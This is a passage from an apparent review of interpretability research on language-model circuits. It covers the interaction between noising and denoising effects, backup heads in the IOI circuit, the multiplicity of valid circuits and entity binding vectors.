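| Chain: the first feeds the second, which writes the answer | 1 each | 1 each | 0 each | 1 |
| Main head with a perfect backup | 0 each | main 1, backup 0 | main −1, backup 0 | 1 |

Noising both heads has the same effect in every case, but the separate noising effects add up to 1 only for the additive pair. They add up to 2 for the AND pair and the chain, and to 0 for the OR pair and the backup pair.

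Denoising distinguishes an AND pair from a chain and finds both members of an OR pair, but it misses the backup. A perfect backup writes nothing on the clean prompt, so copying its clean output into the corrupted run has no effect. The backup scores 0 on every single-head test, just like a head unrelated to the task.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score computed on the intact model can reliably distinguish a backup head from an irrelevant one. The two can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, and differ only once the main head is removed. To find the backup, a researcher has to remove the main head and then retest the others.

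The backups in the IOI circuit are a milder case. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference only fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their usual outputs after the removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The backups weren't completely dormant in the intact model, since they already contributed 0.57 there.

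With more heads, noising a single head and denoising a single head can both show no effect. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a total on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the model answers correctly if the total is at least 6. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

- Corrupting one head in the clean run lowers the total from 10 to 9. The answer is still right, so the noising effect is 0.
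- Restoring one head in the corrupted run raises the total from 0 to 1. The answer is still wrong, so the denoising effect is 0.
- The interaction is therefore 0 − 0 = 0.

This holds for every one of the ten heads, although together they do all the work. A researcher who ranked components by any of the three numbers would find no circuit at all. Testing pairs, triples or sets of four wouldn't help, because corrupting any four heads still leaves a total of 6. It takes five corrupted heads to break the behaviour, and there are

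$$\binom{10}{5} = 252$$

ways to choose them. Likewise, any six heads are enough to produce the right answer, which gives

$$\binom{10}{6} = 210$$

smallest possible circuits. Each is perfectly faithful, and none has a better claim than the others to be the real one.

$Y$ records only whether the answer is right, which is part of the problem. If the researcher measured the total instead, every head would have an effect of 1 out of 10 in both directions. This is one reason to prefer the logit difference to accuracy. But the threshold could also be inside the model, for example in a later neuron that fires only when the total reaches 6. The logit difference would then jump at 6 too, and the researcher would have to know to measure the neuron's input to see the ten contributions.

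### The mathematics of interaction

A noising effect is the denoising effect plus the interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the interaction out in full:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

The four terms are the outputs of the clean run, the denoising run, the noising run and the corrupted run. A positive interaction means the component's effect is larger when the rest of the model is clean than when the rest is corrupted, and a negative one means the effect is smaller.

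How large the interaction can be depends on three things. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the difference in what bypasses it, namely the residual stream and, for a head, the other heads in its layer. Let $\Psi$ be the function that the rest of the model applies to the resulting stream $z$ to produce the output. Then

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_{z \in P} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

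where $P$ is the parallelogram whose corners are the values of the stream in the four runs. The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in that region, or roughly how far the rest of the model is from simply adding up its inputs.

For example, suppose the rest of the model multiplies two numbers, $m$ from the component and $b$ from the bypass. On the clean prompt $m = 2$ and $b = 3$, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. The output is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the other three runs, so the interaction is 6. The bound is also 6, the product of the two changes, 2 and 3, and the curvature of $mb$, which is 1. If the corrupted prompt only halved both numbers, the changes would be 1 and 1.5 and the interaction would drop to 1.5.

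When the effects of the component and the bypass are additive, their interaction is zero no matter how much the two prompts differ. This is mostly the case in the artificial transformers that researchers compile from short programs to use as test models. In real models, the bound implies that very similar prompts will produce little interaction.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by ranking all attention heads by each effect and comparing the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With the unrelated names, the correlations were lower in larger models, down to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The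 lowest value was 0.10, for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 XL.

Similar prompts aren't always the better choice. Tests with prompts that only swap the names also miss the induction heads, so noising and denoising may agree only because the prompts don't vary the information that some components process.

When researchers patch several components at once, they also have to consider interactions among those components. Write $Y_C$ for the output of a clean run in which every component in the set $C$ has its corrupted value, and $Y_\varnothing$ for the ordinary clean run. Then

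$$Y_\varnothing - Y_C = \sum_{M \in C} \text{noising effect}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} X(T)$$

The joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus a term $X(T)$ for every pair, every triple and so on, up to the whole set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these terms cross-interactions. For a pair,

$$X(A,B) = Y_{\{A\}} + Y_{\{B\}} - Y_{\{A,B\}} - Y_\varnothing$$

The cross-interaction of two components is how much the effect of noising one grows when the other already has its corrupted value. It is 1 for the OR pair in the table above and −1 for the AND pair. Redundancy therefore makes a pair's cross-interaction positive, even though it makes a single component's interaction negative.

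For the ten heads, every term for a set of two, three or four is zero. The first nonzero terms are for the 252 sets of five, and each is 1. The terms for larger sets alternate in sign with set size and add up to −251, so the total is 1, the correct joint effect. Ten heads have 1,013 terms for sets of two or more. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which is too many to measure.

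### Interaction in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then measured these quantities for the IOI circuit on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The values below are mean changes in the logit difference. L9H9 stands for layer 9, head 9.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
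| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but its interaction cancels almost 90% of that effect, and the head ranks only twelfth by noising effect. Corrupting L9H6, a name mover, improves the model's performance on average, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that this head hurts performance.

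Denoising misses different heads from noising. L5H5 helps detect that a name occurs twice, which is no use in a corrupted prompt where every name is different. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by noising effect, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 by denoising effect. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank higher by denoising effect (4th to 12th) than by noising effect (15th to 128th). By either ranking, a circuit made of the top 26 heads will leave out part of the known circuit.

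These are averages, and the effects vary a lot between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than its mean.

Scores for single heads are an even worse guide to the effects of whole groups. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by about 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowers it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowers it by 3.68, well short of the sum of about 6.2. This is a smaller drop than from corrupting the circuit alone, as was also the case on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The drop is smaller because the other 118 heads push the model towards the right name while the circuit is working but towards the wrong one once it is corrupted, so corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

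The early MLP blocks in the Greater-Than task show a smaller effect in the other direction. Ablating MLP 1 reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 reduces it by 0.517, but ablating both reduces it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. Both blocks contribute in an ordinary run, and each matters more when the other is ablated, so their functions overlap. This is a mild form of the overdetermination that Mueller described.

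### Backups that are not substitutes

The group results also complicate the usual account of backup name movers. Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, chose eight heads whose direct effect then exceeded 2% of the logit difference, and found that four of them behave like name movers. If those four are substitutes, each should matter more when the name movers are knocked out.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four heads that closely resemble name movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, don't substitute for them. Their noising effects change by at most 0.02 when the three name movers have corrupted values, while the effect of the fourth, L10H6, rises by about 0.10. The clearest substitutes are heads that resemble name movers less closely. L10H2, which attends equally to both names, has an effect that rises from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 normally favours the repeated name and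 lowers the logit difference by 0.36, but it raises the difference by 0.24 when the name movers are corrupted.

This is consistent with what Gong and colleagues found, because they measured how much the eight backups together write directly to the output. The changes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report also add up to about 1.06 across all eight heads, and more than half of that comes from L11H2 alone. The group compensates for the missing name movers, but much of the compensation comes from a head that stops doing harm, and very little comes from the heads that look like spare name movers.

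Single-head scores could easily have led to the wrong conclusion here. All four backups that resemble name movers have negative interaction, as expected of redundant heads. But negative interaction only means that a head matters less when the rest of the model is clean. The score doesn't identify which part of the rest is responsible, and for three of these heads it isn't the name movers.

### Should researchers try to remove interaction?

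Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against using a measure that leaves interaction out. Denoising does this, and it misses the heads that detect repeated names. They see interaction as a useful diagnostic. A large value indicates that a component's score depends on the choice of prompts or on the state of other components, and the sign is a clue to the component's role. Epidemiologists already study interactions for their own sake. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and lower it in older ones, a difference that an average over both groups would have hidden.

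However, the hints can be ambiguous. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interaction, but for different reasons. Corrupting an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads matter less, because they work through it, and makes the negative name movers do less harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative cross-interactions for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head, and take this as a sign of AND structures. But a plain chain would also produce a negative cross-interaction, as the table of pairs shows, so the cross-interaction alone doesn't establish that both inputs are necessary.

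The numbers in the IOI circuit were interpretable because Wang and colleagues had already sorted its heads into groups by function, partly by knocking out whole groups at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn against assuming the same for other models and tasks. Where a function is spread across many components, the interaction between any two mixes many small contributions and is hard to interpret. They add that measuring interaction may narrow the search over sets of components but does not remove the need for it.

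A zero interaction also doesn't show that components work separately. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that measuring the interaction lets researchers identify cases where they can trust their conclusions without searching over sets. The ten heads are a counterexample, because every single-head interaction is zero and so is every cross-interaction among two, three or four heads. This is consistent with the curvature bound, which guarantees a small interaction when curvature is low. A small interaction can also occur when curvature is high, because a threshold curves upwards on one side and downwards on the other, and the two can cancel. A researcher could measure all 2,556 pairs of heads in the 72-head circuit for the box task, find no interaction, and still not know whether the heads work separately or the model has more of them than it needs.

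## Does one behaviour have one circuit?

The ten heads in the last example had 210 smallest circuits, but that example was artificial. Researchers have also found many circuits for one behaviour in trained networks, both by checking every possible circuit in a very small network and by searching a language model for a second circuit unlike the first. Conversely, a single circuit can combine several mechanisms and still pass the usual test of faithfulness.

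### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough for a computer to list and test every circuit. They called a circuit perfect if it gave the right answer on all the validation data after they removed every other neuron and connection.

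An explanation also has to specify what each neuron in the circuit computes. Méloux and colleagues allowed only logic gates, and accepted a gate for a neuron if the activations representing "true" and "false" didn't overlap. The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 valid ways to assign gates to its neurons, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.25 count as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 0.75.

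They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for each input whether it alone is true, and combine the results. To test whether a group of neurons carries out a given step, they replaced those neurons' activations with ones from another input and compared the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same change to that step. They tried two algorithms on the XOR network. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network. So there was no unique circuit, interpretation of a circuit, algorithm or location for an algorithm.

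As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit.

The networks that came closest to a unique explanation had little spare capacity. The narrowest ones had the fewest explanations, and training one network to compute several gates at once also reduced the number, up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs had a mixed effect, with fewer circuits but more interpretations overall. Language models use the same components for many tasks, which by this logic should leave fewer explanations for each. But they are also far larger, and these experiments can't determine which effect is stronger.

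The counts may overstate how many distinct circuits there are. A perfect circuit didn't have to be minimal, so a perfect circuit with one harmless connection added counts as another perfect circuit, and many of the 85 may differ only in this way. The AND and OR readings in the example above describe the same neuron, whose activation rises in steps, and they conflict only because that activation has to be converted to a yes or no. XOR has only four possible inputs, so two circuits have few chances to disagree. The counts are too low in other ways, because Méloux and colleagues did not consider gates spread over several neurons and, in the larger experiments, skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

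They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last layers, only three neurons wide, had 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Whether it matters that several circuits can explain one behaviour depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works. For someone who wants to know how the network actually computes its answer, picking the smallest circuit is a poor way to choose between explanations, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different one.

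### Two circuits for the IOI task

Nobody can list all the circuits in GPT-2 small, so *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used an optimiser to find one circuit, then ran the optimiser again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

They built on a method called DiscoGP, which gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. A function $\sigma$ converts this into a value between 0 and 1, which indicates how strongly the optimiser favours keeping the edge. The optimiser adjusts the numbers to meet three goals: the circuit should do the task, it should have few edges, and the rest of the model should fail without it. Chen and colleagues added a fourth term to the loss:

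$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all edges and $R$ is the set of edges in the circuit already found. Every edge carries a penalty to keep the circuit small, and edges in $R$ carry an extra one. The optimiser will reuse an edge in $R$ only if it contributes enough to the task to outweigh both penalties.

They also used a stricter form of removal than most circuit studies. Edges outside the circuit carry zeros, instead of values from a corrupted prompt, so the circuit has to work alone. (They call a circuit that can do this a "sheaf".)

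On the IOI task, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, out of about 32,500. Both ranked the right name above the repeated one on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other tasks, mostly grammar, the penalty produced pairs that overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was over 90% accurate.

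Other methods are unstable too. ACDC has to examine the heads in a layer in some order, usually by number. When Chen and colleagues varied this order, ACDC selected 608 different edges in total, but only 174 of them were in every circuit. Reasonable searches therefore don't all find the same set of edges. Chen and colleagues also argue that a task has several distinct mechanisms, all active in the normal model, but their own results give some reasons to doubt this.

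Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else left about 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, but accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. If the second circuit could do the task independently inside the full model, the model should still have been able to do it, as it can when one head of an OR pair fails. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the remaining edges disrupt the second circuit once the first is gone.

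The circuits also seem to have a common core. In 20 further independent runs with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. The subgraph made up of those 11 edges still got more than 90% of prompts right. Chen and colleagues searched it for the smallest part that worked and found three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%.

These three edges lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head L10H7, and from that head to the output. L10H7 is a negative name mover, so in the intact model it lowers the score of the right answer. It may succeed here because its queries and keys receive no input, so it attends equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary". If this conjecture is right, the three-edge circuit works because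 everything else is set to zero, and it solves the task in a way that the intact model does not.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is dispensable. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or above. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which is hard to explain if the edges simply form a chain, because removing one would already break it. When they prohibited all three, the search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the whole task, but it did find good separate circuits for prompts that mention the indirect object first and prompts that mention the subject first. This shows that no edge is essential everywhere, but IOI may also really be two tasks with partly different mechanisms.

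How much circuits overlap also depends on the measure of success. A circuit passed if it ranked one name above another, regardless of the rest of its output. With a different method, edge pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the optimiser only had to get the answer right, and by 34% when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. On a task about completing Python documentation, the figures were 10.9% and 34.4%. Chen and colleagues think the stricter target makes the optimiser keep edges unrelated to the task. They may be right, but the difference also means that some of the non-uniqueness comes from the looser target.

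### A proof by counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the outputs, so that the effect of a circuit is the sum of the effects of its edges.
2. There are $\binom{E}{s}$ ways to choose $s$ edges out of $E$, and this number grows very quickly.
3. Divide the range of each output into intervals of width $\delta$. If no edge contributes more than $B$ to any output, and there are $D$ outputs across all the prompts, the possible results fall into at most $(\lceil 2sB/\delta \rceil + 1)^D$ boxes.
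4. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must share a box, so their summed effects differ by at most $\delta$. If there are many more, two circuits in the same box must also have little overlap.
5. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, such small differences don't change which answer wins.

Step 4 shows only that two circuits agree with each other. They might both produce the same nonsense, since the counting doesn't show that either is close to the full model. The formal theorem fills this gap by assuming that there are two sets of edges with low overlap and matching contributions, and that pruning barely changes the model's outputs.

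The counting argument also stops working once there are enough prompts. In the simplified graph used for the proof, each head and each MLP block has one edge, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$, or about $9 \times 10^{46}$, circuits. If each prompt has a single output with only ten intervals, 47 prompts produce $10^{47}$ boxes. That is more than the number of circuits, so the argument no longer guarantees that two boxes share a circuit. With a finer graph, the argument still fails, but only at a larger number of prompts.

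The first step, which assumes that each edge makes a fixed contribution, is also doubtful. That assumption might be a fair approximation for small changes to the model, but setting 96% of the edges to zero is a large change. The large interactions in the IOI circuit also suggest that contributions are not fixed. The case for low-overlap circuits therefore depends almost entirely on the circuits that Chen and colleagues found, because the theorem adds very little support.

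### Different circuits, same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that share few edges can still carry out the same procedure. They kept the task fixed and changed the words in it. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again. The model should then repeat the target.

They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth condition that mixed all four. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

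The circuits' structure alone suggested that the models process rare and common words differently. In every Pythia model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four larger models, rarer words also had bigger circuits. But even circuits from the same band were quite different. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits, yet those circuits worked equally well on each other's prompts.

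Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges found in only one condition and added them to the edges shared by all five. If the condition-specific edges handled, say, rare words, adding them should have helped mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. In the 70-million-parameter model, 81% carried over. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

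The circuits also had a common core, if it was defined loosely enough. The edges shared by all five conditions recovered between 14% (in the largest model) and 71% (in the smallest) of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges shared by at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. When the search is noisy, a strict intersection can exclude edges that most runs select. An edge with an 80% chance of selection in each of five independent runs has a 94% chance of appearing in at least three, but only a 33% chance of appearing in all five. Its chance of appearing in all of 20 runs is about 1%, so the intersection that Chen and colleagues report is tiny partly because they require an edge to appear in every run. But that can't explain why pairs of their circuits overlap so little.

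Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another, in the layer where this worked best. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The models seem to store the word to be copied in the same format whether it is rare or common.

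A negative result like this is informative only if the tests could have detected a real difference. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model must copy a word from earlier in the prompt, as before, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers damaged the memorised answers but not copying. The two rules therefore depended on different components. The researchers ran the same circuit search on these six models.

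| | Overlap between circuits, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Benefit that carries over to other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Two rules, six small models | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

The tests clearly distinguished these two mechanisms. But one ran mainly through attention heads and the other through MLP blocks, which makes them unusually easy to separate. The control doesn't show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components in a pretrained model. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so it would miss the difference between two groups of prompts that use the same edge at different positions.

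A condition's own edges also had a small advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. It disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, and they regard it as an artefact. The disappearance isn't very strong evidence for that, because zeros also reduced the larger models' circuits to near-chance accuracy, where any advantage would be hard to see. Even if the advantage is real, frequency-specific processing makes at most a minor contribution to this task. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement had a similar result, with 94% to 99% of the benefit carrying over.

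These findings make non-uniqueness less of a concern. The core shared by all five conditions contained between 85% and 100% of the standard copying mechanism, which is built from previous-token and induction heads. A researcher who ran ACDC once would get a list of edges that nobody else would reproduce exactly, but could still correctly identify the procedure from it. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

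The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues also leave open how much of the variety among circuits comes from the model itself. The search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may describe one computation equally well, or the model may contain independent routes to the same answer. They have direct evidence for the first two possibilities, but to establish the third they would have to ablate several circuits separately and together.

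### Edges or whole components

Circuit studies sometimes disagree because researchers leave different edges intact when they test a circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to a hundred later components and the circuit contains one of those edges. Edge-level evaluation leaves only that edge intact, while source-level evaluation leaves all hundred, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

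In Pythia-1.4b, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. Edges outside the core account for the entire 85-point gap. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level scores as the main measure and treat source-level scores as an upper bound.

Source-level evaluation is still reasonable for claims only about which components matter. It is misleading as evidence for claims about specific connections, or as a way to compare two circuits, because circuits with very different connections can receive the same near-perfect score.

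The same distinction affects the two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found. Their overlap is 4.1% for edges but 64.2% for components. Much of the component overlap would be expected by chance, because each circuit uses about 70% of all the components in the graph, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%. The circuits are therefore sparse in the edges they use but not in the number of components.

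### One circuit, several mechanisms

Most search methods average each edge's importance over all the prompts and then keep the highest-scoring edges. Suppose half the prompts use one mechanism and half use another. An edge that scores 1 on the first half and 0 on the second has an average of 0.5, so it outranks an edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt. The top of the list will contain edges from both mechanisms. If only 5% of prompts used the second mechanism, its edges would average 0.05 and probably drop out.

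Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced such a mixture deliberately. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct additions such as "10 + 50 =" and box prompts with two objects, and used EAP-IG to find the top 5% of edges for each task and for an equal mixture. These are the resulting faithfulness scores:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
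|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits fail on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore a combination of two circuits, which its faithfulness scores would not show.

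A dataset for a single task could accidentally contain a mixture like that of addition and boxes, so Rai and colleagues created 32 variants of four tasks. For example, they changed the number of people in the IOI sentence or the position of the box being asked about, or replaced names with labels such as "Person X". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise would explain. They tested 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

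| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding (boxes) | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. With eight boxes in the prompt, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Sequence completion, which is close to the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, had no failures. That fits their conclusion that copying has one mechanism, and suggests that entity binding may be different.

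Overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they transferred. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. Even 0.45 is far higher than the overlap between Chen and colleagues' two perfect IOI circuits.

### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits, an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery. They use EAP-IG to score every edge separately for each prompt. They then find the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of a prompt's total score, and record only whether each edge is in that set. They compress each prompt's long record to 20 numbers, group prompts with similar numbers, and find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

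The method separates different tasks well. In GPT-2 small, it sorted a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups without access to the task labels, and no group contained both tasks. Circuits from the IOI groups were nearly useless on sequence completion, and vice versa. When Rai and colleagues divided the prompts at random, every group contained both tasks and every circuit worked on both.

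Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the grouping put 100% of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the box prompts into groups dominated by one variant. The evidence that these groups use different mechanisms was weaker. The group circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently reveal more structure than a random division.

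The researchers also had to choose how many groups to look for. Within tasks, they set this to the number of variants they had created, because the automatic criterion produced too many groups. A researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know how many variants it contained. There is also no good way yet to assign a new prompt to a group, or to interpret a group whose prompts have nothing obvious in common.

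A deeper limitation is that the method groups prompts by which edges matter, and edges are an unreliable sign of mechanism. It may separate prompts that use interchangeable routes for the same procedure, and it may group together prompts that use different mechanisms if those mechanisms share most of their edges. Rai and colleagues describe the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right.

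### What failed transfer can establish

A transfer test is better evidence than a comparison of edges because it measures whether a circuit works, not just whether it resembles another circuit. It would have shown that Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits were interchangeable and that the addition and box circuits were not. However, either result can be misleading.

A circuit may transfer even when the mechanisms differ. The mixed circuit works on both addition and boxes because it contains parts for each. A circuit with more components than one variant of a task needs might also contain the parts for another variant by accident, and source-level evaluation makes this more likely. The same component can also do different things on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which a name mover in the IOI circuit kept its general role but carried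 different internal signals depending on the sentence template.

Conversely, a circuit may fail to transfer even though the mechanism is the same. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The gap looks like the one-way transfer that Rai and colleagues observed in 86 pairs, but they kept every circuit at 5% of the edges, so their circuits did not differ in size. However, a harder variant may need more edges than this limit allows, so a circuit for an easier variant may lack edges that the harder one needs.

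The search method may also miss parts of the mechanism. In all but the smallest Pythia model, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%. Rai and colleagues' box circuit scored just 0.60 on its own prompts, so it was incomplete even for those. If two incomplete circuits for one mechanism lack different parts, each could fail on the other's prompts.

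The seven pairs in which both directions failed are therefore the best evidence that one task can contain several mechanisms, because neither circuit can be a larger version of the other. This evidence would be stronger if the failures persisted with larger circuits, or if ablating one set of components damaged one variant but not the other, as in the two-rule models.

The drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is less conclusive, despite its size. Rai and colleagues give it as an example of an asymmetry, so the circuit for the eighth box does work for the first. The circuits also change gradually between positions. Those for neighbouring boxes overlap by 0.60 to 0.76, which falls steadily to 0.41 for the first and eighth, and transfer weakens along with it. Two entirely separate mechanisms, one for early boxes and one for late ones, would more naturally produce a sudden break. A gradual change fits better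 with several mechanisms that are active at every position and whose relative influence shifts along the list, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found with their mismatched lists.

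## How do models keep several entities apart?

A prompt might put a bottle in box C, a pen in box A, a ball in box Q and a rock in box N, and end with a question about which box the pen is in. In the text, "A" is about as close to "ball" as to "pen", so proximity alone doesn't determine the answer. While processing the list, the model has to store some record that "A" belongs with "pen", then retrieve it when it reaches the question.

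### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model puts matching tags on both members of a pair. On the box prompt, "bottle" and "C" would get tag 1, "pen" and "A" tag 2, and so on. To answer the question, the model reads the tag on "pen" and looks for the box with the same tag. They called the tags binding IDs and suggested that each is a vector, which the model simply adds to its representation of the word:

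$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is the entity (the pen), $a$ is its attribute (box A) and $k$ is the number of the pair. The $f$ terms represent the words and the $b$ terms are the tags.

If this is right, a researcher should be able to swap two tags without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt tried this in LLaMA-30B with prompts about two people, each living in the capital of a different country. They subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. Because the countries vary across samples, their differences average out, leaving the difference between the two tags. Feng and Steinhardt then added this vector to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model still answered according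 to the original text.

| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
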